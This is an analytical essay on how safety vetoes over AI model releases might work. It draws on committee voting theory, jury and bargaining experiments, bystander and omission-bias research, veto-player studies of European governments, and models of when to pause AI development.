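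In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) asked how many votes a committee of a given size should require to approve a project. A simple majority is best when the average project is worth nothing and reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to refuse a good one. The committee should require more than a majority when the average project loses money and reviewers are more likely to make the first mistake. A larger committee should require more votes, but the number required should grow more slowly than the membership.

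For five reviewers and the 100 candidates, their formula gives three votes as the best requirement when the damage from a harmful release is between about 0.8 and 27 times the gain from a safe one. Four votes are best from there up to about 970 times, and all five reviewers should have to agree only above that. These ranges are wide, so a company could choose a sensible rule with only a rough estimate of the damage. Giving every reviewer a veto is right only when the possible harm is enormous compared with the benefit, or when nearly all candidates are harmful.

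Combining the two arrangements can also make both kinds of mistake rarer than they are with one reviewer. Suppose two pairs of reviewers examine each model, both members of a pair must agree, and approval from either pair is enough. This passes 96 per cent of safe models and 8 per cent of harmful ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that adding enough of these layers would eliminate mistakes. They add that the cost of reviewing prevents anyone from doing this, and the cost depends on the design. When approvals come in sequence, later reviewers see only what earlier ones passed, whereas every member of a committee has to study every project.

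In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers tell each other only "yes" or "no". Sah and Stiglitz defend this as a simple picture of organisations in which nobody has time to learn everything the others know. A safety committee that reads the test team's raw results can do better than the figures above, because it can see how close the team came to refusing.

### Voting as if everyone else had approved

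All these figures assume that reviewers vote according to their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a voter who thinks ahead would sometimes vote against that evidence, and that this does the most harm under unanimity rules. They wrote about juries that must be unanimous to convict. In a release committee, a vote to release corresponds to a vote to convict, and a harmful release corresponds to the conviction of an innocent defendant.

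Suppose each of twelve committee members can veto a model's release. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and half of all candidate models are harmful. One member's test indicates that the model is harmful. That member's vote affects the outcome only if the other eleven all approve, so the member should decide as if they have. If the others voted honestly, there are eleven good results and one bad one. Each good result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by four and each bad one divides them by four, so the odds are about a million to one in favour of safety, and the member would do better to approve.

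But every other member can reason in the same way, and then eleven approvals no longer mean eleven good tests. In equilibrium, members with bad results approve just often enough that, if the other eleven have approved, a member with a bad result has no reason to prefer approving to vetoing, or the reverse. If members want to be 90 per cent sure that a model is safe before releasing it, a member with a bad test approves it 58 per cent of the time.

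Feddersen and Pesendorfer calculated that, in this case, the committee releases 0.69 per cent of harmful models and blocks about 65 per cent of safe ones under unanimity. If eight votes are enough, it releases 0.11 per cent and blocks 6.6 per cent. Unanimity therefore leads to about six times as many harmful releases and ten times as many wrongful blocks. If members voted honestly under unanimity, the committee would release practically no harmful models but block 93 per cent of safe ones.

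Solving their equations for other sizes shows what one more veto holder does.

| Members, each with a veto | Harmful models released | Safe models blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.36% | 57% |
| 8 | 0.61% | 63% |
| 12 | 0.69% | 65% |
| Very many | 0.84% | 70% |

In a committee of two or three, everyone votes honestly, and adding a veto has the usual effect of reducing harmful releases and increasing wrongful blocks. Once there are four members, people start to discount their own doubts, and each further veto holder makes both mistakes more frequent. If real committees behaved like this, a fifth veto would not be justified, however terrible a harmful release might be.

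The assumption that half of all models are harmful matters less than it seems to, although it looks unsuitable for AI releases. A committee that expects only 5 per cent to be harmful gets exactly the same figures if its members want to be 99.4 per cent sure a model is safe before approving it, which is reasonable where the danger is serious. The assumption that people reason this way at all is more doubtful, because a worried safety expert may simply vote no. Laboratory tests of jury voting are relevant to that question, and they belong with the other experiments on veto holders.

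### Retrials, discussion and a separate veto

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) points out that the jury in this argument differs from real ones. In the original model, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant. In many real trials, an acquittal must also be unanimous, and a jury that cannot agree leads to a mistrial and perhaps another trial. Jurors also talk to each other before they vote. Coughlan found that with either change to the model, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, meaning that no juror gains by voting against their own evidence if the others vote honestly. Unanimity then produces fewer mistakes than any other rule. An earlier version with the same title (Coughlan, 1997) analyzed retrials and discussion separately.

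Retrials help because they change when a vote matters. Suppose a company releases a model if all reviewers approve, shelves it if all refuse, and orders a fresh review if they split. A reviewer who gets a bad test result may now decide the outcome either because everyone else approved or because everyone else refused. If everyone else refused, their votes support the bad result. Having the deciding vote is therefore no longer a sign that the model is probably safe, so the reviewer has less reason to ignore a bad result.

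If a fresh, independent pair of reviewers takes over after every split, the company releases 0.3 harmful models and blocks 1.2 safe ones out of the 100 candidates, compared with 1 and 9.5 when the test team decides alone. A safe model needs 1.2 rounds of review on average and a harmful one 1.5, and the model stays unreleased until a pair agrees. A panel of twelve members who are each right 80 per cent of the time would agree unanimously in only about 7 per cent of reviews, so it would need about 15 rounds to reach a verdict. Each fresh pair must also be able to reach a different view, which is hard if only a few people in the world understand the danger or if everyone relies on the same tests.

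It is easier to have the twelve members share their test results, so that they can all see whether the evidence meets their shared standard of 90 per cent. Seven good tests out of twelve are enough for that. Such a committee would release 0.39 per cent of harmful models and block 1.9 per cent of safe ones, which is far better than silent voting under unanimity. But members will be candid only if they want roughly the same thing. Someone much keener on release than the others might hide a bad result, and someone much more cautious might exaggerate one. This is a real worry when a developer has product managers and safety researchers on the same committee. Requiring members to circulate their written test results before the meeting would reduce it.

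Another remedy is to let members express doubts without using a veto. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) compares unanimity rules with majority rules that include a veto. Under majority rule with a veto, each member can vote for the proposal, vote against it, or veto it. A veto stops the proposal, and if nobody uses one, the majority decides. A member with mild doubts can therefore vote "no" and have that vote count as evidence without blocking the proposal on its own, whereas an ordinary unanimity rule forces the member to either hide those doubts or block the proposal.

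Bouton and colleagues proved that majority rules with a veto are Pareto superior to the commonly used unanimity rules, meaning that switching makes nobody worse off and somebody better off. In a broad class of situations, no other rule does better on average. If twelve members share the same aim, none has a reason to use the veto, and the committee gets the low error rates of majority voting. A member who knows that the proposal would be unacceptable to them, whatever the others have found, can still block it.

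In a plain summary published by the World Economic Forum (2015), the three economists also recommend a simple version called unanimity with constructive abstention, which lets a doubtful member abstain without blocking the decision. They add that laboratory experiments strongly supported the rule. A safety committee could apply it with a ballot that distinguishes "I would not release this" from "this must not be released". This works only if members use the stronger option sparingly, and a member who expects to be blamed for an accident might choose it every time.

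### What a month of delay is worth

Applying the break-even condition requires estimating what a delay loses and what it saves. Recent estimates cover the most extreme case, the arrival of AI far more capable than people, but not the delay of an ordinary product.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the loss in years of life for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching immediately would then give people a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

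A veto is more often a choice about when to launch than about whether to, and for that Bostrom gives a formula. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best waiting time is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

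or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk halves every year, a starting risk of 20 per cent justifies a wait of about two and a half years. A risk of 5 per cent justifies seven months, and a risk of 1 per cent justifies no wait at all. When the risk is already low, a month of delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least 0.2 percentage points of risk, which is roughly the share of people who would die of other causes during that month.

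Bostrom then assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system, and slows down again after they have dealt with the easier problems. In many of these cases, the best policy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. A veto over release would act at that stage, so this result is more favourable to safety vetoes than the 97 per cent figure.

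Another version adds a safety test each time researchers cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its remaining risk. A system with a 90 per cent risk therefore fails most of its tests, but it is hard to tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one this way. The decision-maker launches early if the tests go well and waits if they don't, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's calculations this is always better than having no tests, sometimes because the launch comes sooner and sometimes because it is safer. A veto holder could carry out such a policy by responding to test results, but not by imposing the same six-month delay on every model.

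Bostrom also lists ways in which pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early uses up people's willingness to pause later, and compliance paperwork can crowd out real safety work. A short moratorium can also become permanent. This could happen if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy. Unlike old and sick people, they can wait decades, and each new group of decision-makers might find its own reasons to postpone. A safety committee of mid-career professionals would have the same bias toward delay.

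The evaluation counts only people who already exist, and Bostrom acknowledges that even very long delays can be justified if one also counts possible future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people will nevertheless quote it in favour of going faster. Bostrom replied that the analysis is only one element of a fuller view, not what he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the break-even condition, the dispute is about *x*₂, that is, whether the loss from a catastrophe is the remaining years of eight billion people or the whole human future.

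Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines how much danger a month of delay removes. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. Running the current system adds risk every month, and moving to a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A month's pause is worth taking if the safety knowledge it produces lowers the total risk still ahead by more than the risk of running the current system for another month.

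The numbers in Gan's main scenario come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. In this scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control. A one-month pause at the start of this period, with the usual amount of safety research, lowers that chance by about 3 percentage points. The benefit shrinks as the systems become more dangerous. From about month 16 a pause adds risk, because the laboratory is already running a dangerous system, which a veto on the next one does not stop, and little development remains that new safety research could make safer.

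How long a pause helps depends on how the laboratory uses the time. If it moves its research computers to safety work, knowledge grows about twice as fast and a pause helps until nearly month 17. If it gives all its computing power to customers, a pause stops helping before month 15. Gan calculates that if a laboratory spends a year on safety research and then puts all its spare computing power into it, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of its services over five years. This plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. If research is as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of learning is enough to keep monthly risk under the same limit, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value.

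A saving of three percentage points for a month's pause is about fifteen times what Bostrom's formula would require, although Bostrom counts extinction and Gan counts loss of control, which people might survive. The 75 per cent risk is also far above most estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk were 10 per cent and safety research were just as productive, the first month would save about 0.8 points, still above the requirement. The weakest assumption is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in these units. If it were a tenth of what Gan assumes, the early pause in the 10 per cent scenario would no longer meet Bostrom's requirement.

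Bostrom and Gan also differ on when to pause. Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to happen on the finished system, while in Gan's main scenario the best time is right at the start. They disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones. When Gan assumes that half of the early knowledge becomes useless and that research becomes three times as productive, the best starting point moves to month 9, but waiting until then only lowers the final risk from 30 per cent to 27. On these figures, a veto over training runs would capture most of the benefit of a pause, and a company with a veto only over the final release might not be able to use it until the most valuable months had passed.

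## How people behave when they hold a veto in experiments

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's warning about unanimity depends on people reasoning cleverly enough to discount their own doubts. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, extended the warning to evidence of varying strength and cited early laboratory results by McKelvey and Palfrey that roughly fitted the theory. In the full experiment, individuals voted much as the theory predicted, but the mistakes their groups made were quite different from its predictions.

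### Two jars and a vote

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave students a problem modelled on a jury trial. The experimenters picked one of two jars at random, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other had the colours reversed. Each student privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, which indicated the right jar 70 per cent of the time, and the group then voted on which jar it was. Everyone earned 50 cents if the group was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

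The groups had three or six members. In some, a majority could convict, while in others every member had to agree, so any member could veto a conviction. Some groups also took a straw poll before the real vote. Convicting an innocent defendant again stands for a harmful release, and acquitting a guilty one stands for a wrongful block.

Without a straw poll, members whose own ball pointed to innocence voted to convict at these rates:

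| Group and rule | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three members, majority | 0% | 6% |
| Three members, unanimity | 31% | 36% |
| Six members, majority | 0% | 21% |
| Six members, unanimity | 65% | 48% |

Between a third and a half of the veto holders with doubts voted against their own evidence. Few of them probably solved the equations, but they understood that a lone doubt should count for less because a veto changes the outcome only if everyone else has approved.

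Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that groups of six convicted fewer innocent defendants when they had to agree unanimously than when they decided by majority, the opposite of the theory's prediction for groups. Multiplying out the individual voting rates shows how this can happen. The figures below are for six members and assume that everyone with evidence of guilt votes to convict.

| Rule | Innocent convicted: theory | Innocent convicted: at observed rates | Guilty acquitted: theory | Guilty acquitted: at observed rates |
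| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 7% | 25% | 26% | 15% |
| Unanimity | 19% | 7% | 49% | 64% |

Small departures from the theory have large effects here because a unanimous conviction requires all six votes. When members with doubts vote to convict 48 per cent of the time, instead of the 65 per cent the theory predicts, the chance that all six convict an innocent defendant falls by nearly two thirds. Under majority rule, where the theory predicts that members follow their evidence, stray votes to convict raised the chance of convicting an innocent defendant.

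Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both the individual votes and the group results with a model called quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and they expect others to do the same. They make more mistakes when a mistake would reduce their payoff less. One vote in a group of six seldom decides the outcome, so a careless vote lowers the voter's expected payoff only slightly. Under unanimity, however, one careless vote to acquit blocks a conviction. If every member has even a small fixed chance of voting to acquit, a large enough group will almost never convict.

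At the observed rates, going from three veto holders to six cuts wrongful convictions from about 17 per cent to 7 but raises wrongful acquittals from about 47 per cent to 64. The equivalent for AI is fewer harmful releases but more wrongful blocks, which is the usual trade-off. In theory, both mistakes become more common beyond the fourth veto holder, but that pattern does not appear in these votes. Safety vetoes therefore probably do block harmful releases, even when their holders second-guess themselves, but they can also block many good ones.

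### Letting members talk

A straw poll should remove most of the guesswork. As Duggan and Martinelli note, one non-binding vote is enough for jurors to share everything they know if each piece of evidence is a yes or no. In the jar experiment, most members revealed their ball honestly in the poll. Evidence about a model comes in degrees, though, and a yes-or-no poll doesn't distinguish a faint doubt from an alarming result, so a safety committee would also need to discuss the evidence.

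Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without free discussion before the vote. Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different outcomes, in line with the theory. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and led groups to better decisions under every rule.

The experimenters also varied whether members wanted the same thing or had conflicting interests. Even when their interests conflicted, players mostly sent their messages to the whole group and told the truth about their evidence. This is mildly reassuring for a committee that mixes product managers with safety researchers. But a manager has more reason to hide evidence, because revealing an inconvenient test might lose them a product launch, whereas a student who revealed an inconvenient ball lost at most a little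 money. Players also gave up nothing by talking. A committee that gets the test results the evening before a launch has little time to discuss them, so it is closer to the groups that voted in silence, where the voting rule makes a large difference.

Laboratory evidence also supports keeping the veto separate from the ordinary "no". Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, compared plain unanimity with their rule of majority voting plus a veto option. The published version of 2017 reports that the rule with the separate veto did better, as they had predicted, and that strategic voting described people's behaviour fairly well. They also found that how the choice was framed affected behaviour, and used this to study how less sophisticated voters affect the rule's benefits. A company that adopts such a ballot should therefore test its wording, because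 the rule turns back into unanimity if members read "veto" as a stronger way of writing "no".

### What a veto holder can extract

The jar experiments leave out bargaining, since participants only choose which jar to name. A release committee can ask for something in return for its approval, such as more testing or narrower access. Economists study this kind of bargaining by having groups divide a sum of money that shrinks until they agree.

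The case against giving every member of a group a veto goes back to Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They compared voting rules by the harm a decision does to people who voted against it and the time and effort members spend reaching it. The harm falls to zero when everyone must agree, but they expected unanimity to take the most time and effort because each member could hold out for concessions.

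Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested the claim about holding out. Groups of three Oxford students divided £20. The computer picked one of them at random to propose a split, and all three voted. If the proposal failed, the money shrank by 10 per cent and the computer picked a proposer again. Some sessions required two votes to pass a split, and others required all three.

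Unanimity would cause more delay than majority rule even if people behaved the same way under both. Suppose one member of a group of three makes a proposal, and each of the other two accepts it 80 per cent of the time. At least one of them accepts 96 per cent of the time, which is enough for a majority, but both accept only 64 per cent of the time. Miller and Vanberg found that individuals also rejected more offers under unanimity, which added to the delay, although a veto could instead have made people hesitate to be the one who blocks a deal. If the acceptance rate in the example fell to 70 per cent, only 49 per cent of proposals would pass under unanimity.

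Although unanimous groups took longer to agree, they shared the money more equally and every member received some of it, whereas under majority rule a proposer can leave one person with nothing. For a safety committee, the equivalent of a larger share is a stronger safeguard. Holding out is useful if members want protections that the release needs, but it is wasteful if each is pressing for a favourite project.

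#### One veto in a group of three

Most proposals for safety vetoes give the power to one body, while others in the company have only a vote or an opinion. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied this arrangement by giving one member of each group of three a veto. Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007) describes two versions of the experiment. In "urgent" committees, the money available shrank by half after every failed proposal, and in the others by only 5 per cent.

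Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without one. Veto players received larger shares, whether they made the proposal or responded to it. Members without a veto accepted smaller shares than people in ordinary majority groups, and veto players held out for more than either of those groups. Members without a veto tended to favour each other when proposing and voting, but they did not end up with more money.

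A veto player who could also make the proposal was especially powerful. Sung suggests limiting veto holders' right to propose, for example by not letting them chair the committee. That advice suits a group dividing money, where any gain for the veto player is a loss for someone else. But a safety committee with the power to draft proposals would pull releases towards its own ideal point, as in the line example, and the company may have created the committee for that purpose. Still, the experiment gives a reason to decide deliberately who drafts proposals, rather than leaving it to whoever runs the meeting.

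In theory, a player who holds the only veto can get almost everything when the players lose little by delaying. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) shows this for a game in which three players have up to 20 rounds to agree on how to divide 120 points. A randomly chosen player proposes a division in each round. The points don't shrink between rounds, but everyone gets nothing if the last round fails. A proposal needs five votes. One "strong" player has three votes and the two weak players have two each, so nothing passes without the strong player.

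In the last round, people should accept almost anything, so the proposer takes all the points and each player can expect 40 on average. In the round before, the strong player keeps 80 when proposing and must be offered 40 otherwise, which averages 53. A weak player can expect only 33, because the strong player needs only one weak player's agreement and can leave the other out. In each earlier round, the strong player's minimum is higher and the weak players' is lower. In the first round, the strong player can expect 118 points and each weak player one.

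Drouvelis and colleagues then added a fourth player with a single vote and kept the requirement at five. The two weak players and the new player together had five votes, so they could pass a proposal without the strong player, whose expected share dropped to about 45 points. In sessions with 160 Nottingham students, average earnings moved in the predicted directions. A company could remove a safety veto in the same way, perhaps without noticing, by adding members to a committee without changing the number of votes needed for approval.

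#### Weak vetoes and useful delays

A veto may also be partial. *Why do People Veto?* (2000) starts from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. The experiment varied the strength of the responder's veto. Responders valued having a veto but cared little about how strong it was, while proposers feared stronger vetoes more. If safety staff are similar, they might be content with a power to delay a release for thirty days, although the chief executive would take a full veto far more seriously. Their satisfaction with the power would then be a poor guide to whether it affects release plans.

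All these games treat delay as a loss, but delaying a release may allow better safeguards. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) describes an experiment, based on a theory by Eraslan and Merlo, in which the amount to be divided can grow. Suppose three people can share 10 now or expect to share 13 later, after allowing for the wait. Each can expect about 4.3 from waiting. Under majority rule, a proposer can win one partner's vote by offering 4.3 and keep 5.7, so the deal passes now and the group loses 3. Under unanimity, the proposer would need both partners' votes, which would leave only 1.3, and therefore prefers to wait. Because each person has a veto, nobody can be excluded from a later deal, so all three gain by waiting.

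The theory assumes that everyone agrees on how much the later deal is worth. People at an AI developer often disagree about exactly that, but the argument still shows that slower decisions in a committee with vetoes do not by themselves prove waste.

### When someone else might say no

A second veto can lose all its value if each holder relies on the other. Whether holders rely on each other that much depends on what they think will happen if they do nothing.

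The best-known recent experiment on shared responsibility used a different arrangement. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money to agree to the killing of laboratory mice. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the other, eight people decided at the same time, and eight mice died if even one person agreed. About 46 per cent agreed when deciding alone and about 59 per cent in groups. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were more willing to agree, and the researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment about charity donations.

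In this design one "yes" is enough to cause the harm, so a person who refuses can expect, nearly always correctly, that somebody else will agree. Even if people in groups agreed only as often as those deciding alone, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight would contain at least one willing member. If the killing had required all eight to agree, it would have happened in about one or two groups in a hundred, even at the higher rate of agreement seen in groups. AI developers who can each release a dangerous model without the others' consent are in a similar position, and can argue that "someone will do it anyway" when a rival is close behind. Veto holders inside one company can't use this excuse, because one "no" stops the release.

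In *Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017), one or two people sent a message to a receiver and could gain at the receiver's expense. Two senders were more willing to harm the receiver than a single sender was, whether by lying or by sending an honest but unfavourable message. The increase appeared only when the two could share the responsibility. Two managers who sign a release together might find it easier to sign than either would alone, particularly if both expect a bonus from it.

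People who hold a veto may be tempted not to use it because they expect somebody else to object. The closest laboratory match is an experiment about emergencies, in which one person's action is enough to prevent the harm. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices, a recording, then appeared to have a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four. The average response time rose from 52 seconds for students who thought they were the only listener to 166 seconds for those who thought there were four others.

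Each student was the only real listener, but if members of real groups had acted independently at these rates, someone would have helped 86 per cent of the time with two listeners and 84 per cent with five. That is no better than the rate for one person who feels solely responsible. If safety reviewers behaved the same way, a company could go from one veto holder to five without stopping any more harmful releases, while each reviewer would still mistakenly block some safe ones.

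Safety reviewers may not do as badly as the students on the intercom. Fischer, Krueger, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2011), who combined decades of such experiments in *The bystander-effect*, found that people held back less when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Reviewers also differ from the students because a company can tell them exactly what to check. If one veto holder answers for biology and another for cybersecurity, neither can assume that the other has checked their area. Giving five people the same file and the same question would recreate Darley and Latané's conditions much more closely.

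Blame can also push a veto holder towards approval. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2015), people voted one after another on how to divide money between themselves and others who had no vote. Those without a vote could then punish individual voters, and they punished the person who cast the deciding vote for an unpopular outcome more than the other voters. Some voters seem to have voted strategically so that someone later in the line would have to cast the deciding vote. A safety reviewer who refuses a release that everyone else has approved always casts the deciding vote, so colleagues who lose a launch know whom to blame, whereas the blame for a harmful release is spread over everyone who approved it.

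### Leaning towards no

Other experiments suggest that people refuse too much. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked students to imagine inheriting a large sum and choosing among investments that included shares and government bonds. Some read that the money was in cash, and others that most of it was already in one of the investments. More students chose an option when they read that it was the existing arrangement, even though they also read that switching would cost almost nothing.

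Veto rules already favour the status quo, and this status quo bias adds to that advantage by making each holder more likely to prefer no release. The experiment has held up reasonably well. *Revisiting status quo bias* (Xiao, Lam, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original questions with 311 Americans recruited online and found the bias clearly in three, including the one about investments, but not in the fourth, a choice between car colours.

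People also tend to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but could itself kill some children. Vaccinating would reduce total deaths as long as the vaccine killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many participants wanted a much safer vaccine than that, and the reluctant ones would accept an average of about 5 deaths in 10,000.

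A reviewer with this attitude counts a death caused by a release about twice as heavily as a death the release would have prevented. Suppose a harmful release does ten times as much damage as a safe one does good. An unbiased reviewer should approve a model once it is at least 91 per cent likely to be safe (10/11), while a reviewer who counts the damage double would insist on 95 per cent (20/21). Even this small increase can hold back many models if the tests rarely give that much confidence.

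Researchers disagree about how common the vaccination result is. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, criticised how earlier studies had asked the question and found little sign of a general bias with their own methods. The evidence for omission bias in moral judgement more broadly looks firmer. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) replicated a classic study in which a tennis player wants a rival to eat a dish that will make the rival ill. People judged the player more harshly for recommending the dish than for keeping silent while the rival ordered it.

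Whether this bias favours caution depends on what happens if reviewers do nothing. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, found that people still leaned towards doing nothing in scenarios where the status quo would change unless somebody intervened. The bias therefore adds to wrongful blocks where a release needs a committee's signature, and to harmful releases where reviewers have to step in to stop one, as OpenAI's directors do.

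### Students, small stakes and safety staff

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student or an online volunteer with little or nothing to lose from a wrong answer. This weakens predictions of how often a safety committee would err more than it weakens comparisons between voting rules. Guarnaschelli and colleagues used the same kind of student and the same payments under majority and unanimity, so the stakes alone can't explain why people with a veto discounted their doubts more. But the 48 per cent figure comes from groups of six students who each saw one coloured ball, so it isn't a sound basis for forecasting how a release committee would behave.

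Larger stakes would probably change some of these results. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy and colleagues (2011) ran the ultimatum game in Indian villages for amounts from under two hours' earnings to about 1,600 hours' worth. Responders rejected low offers much less often as the sums grew, and hardly ever did at the highest stakes. Some of the refusals in small bargaining games may come from people who lose little by making a point. Careless votes should also become rarer when more depends on the outcome. If so, a real committee might behave more as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts than the students did, which would make unanimity less protective than it looked in the laboratory.

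More than money is at stake in a release decision, however. The students voted anonymously, went home an hour or two later and never had to explain themselves to an angry colleague or a public inquiry. They knew how reliable their evidence was and that each jar was equally likely. Safety staff may have to judge a danger that has never occurred, using tests of unknown accuracy, when most of the models they see are harmless. Experience could make them better at this than students, or it could just make them more used to approving models.

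A developer could test its own reviewers with a similar experiment. It could include mock release files with known correct decisions in practice sessions, have some reviewers decide alone and others in groups, and vary whether silence means approval or refusal. It could then count mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals separately. Reviewers would know that no real model was at stake, but the files could contain the kind of evidence they see at work.

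## What statistics on governments show about veto players

Parties that govern together work with each other for years, rather than the hour or two of a laboratory experiment, and the laws they pass are on record. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) used such records to test his own theory. He found 75 significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He counted every party in a government as a veto player, because ignoring a coalition partner can break up the coalition.

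Tsebelis expected a government to pass fewer of these laws the further apart its parties stood on a left-right scale. In his theory, only the two outermost parties on such a scale matter, because a party between them adds no further constraint. He also expected more laws from governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. The data supported all three predictions.

The effect was modest, though. According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003), the most divided government produced about one labour law fewer than a single-party government, which is a noticeable share of the five that the average country passed in the whole decade. But the result depends heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and three of those were in office for a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws. Without the four,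 the relationship is no longer statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it.

The result also varied with the type of government. A minimal winning cabinet is a coalition that needs every one of its parties for a majority in parliament. An oversized coalition could lose at least one party and still have a majority, while a minority government needs votes from the opposition. Governments with parties further apart passed fewer laws in all three groups, but the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. Tsebelis had few governments of the other two types, so he could not tell whether the theory failed for them or he had too little data.

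### A larger count of reforms

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) collected far more data for *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. Their assistants read over 1,000 country policy reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit had written for businesses and others, and filled gaps from OECD surveys. They recorded every concrete change the national government made to social, labour, tax or economic policy, such as a new five-day wait for unemployment benefit, but left out general promises, such as one to fight unemployment. If a bill contained several changes, they counted each one. They found about 5,600 reform measures in 13 countries over 20 years, or about 18 per country per year.

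Angelova and colleagues estimated each party's position from its election manifestos. They could not measure the status quo directly, so they used the average position of the governments in office over the previous four years. They compared different years in the same country, so that lasting national differences, such as a powerful president, would not distort the results.

Angelova and colleagues found no support for the theory in its pure form, which treats every governing party as a veto player. The distance between the governing parties furthest apart made almost no difference to the number of reforms. Separating minimal winning cabinets from the rest revealed a clear effect, but only in those cabinets.

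| Comparison | Difference in reform measures per year |
| --- | --- |
| Year in which the economy shrank, compared with other years | +3.4 |
| Government far from existing policy, compared with one close to it | +4.4 |
| Governing parties far apart, compared with close together: minimal winning cabinets | −5.6 |
| The same comparison in other governments | About +1.6, which could easily be chance |

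"Far" and "close" in the table stand for the 95th and 5th percentiles, and the last figure is scaled up from the estimated effect per unit of distance. A fall of 5.6 measures is about 32 per cent of the yearly average. Across the full range of disagreement, the predicted number of reforms in minimal winning cabinets drops from about 21 a year to 14. That is a large fall but far from gridlock, since the most divided of these coalitions are still predicted to make about two thirds as many reforms as the most united.

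Recession and distance from existing policy predicted reform in every version of the analysis that included them. High unemployment also went with more reforms, but less reliably. The veto effect, by contrast, appeared only after the data were split by type of government. Researchers who split their data often enough will usually find an effect somewhere, but there are two reasons to take this one seriously. First, the split follows from the definition of a veto player, because minimal winning cabinets are the only ones in which the agreement of all the governing parties is both necessary and sufficient to pass a law. Second, Tsebelis's earlier study of labour laws showed the same pattern, although the two studies share many countries and some years.

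A chief executive who can release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice is much like a prime minister whose coalition would keep its majority if one party left. On this evidence, the group's disagreement would not reliably reduce the number of releases. A drop as large as the one seen in minimal winning cabinets would be more plausible if the company needed the group's agreement for every release.

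#### Mixed results elsewhere

Angelova and colleagues report that other tests of the theory on laws have had mixed results. A study of labour market reforms in 20 democracies found that veto players restrained ministers, but a study of major bills in Ireland over half a century found only a marginal effect. A third study, of whether 17 countries ratified international labour conventions, found no effect.

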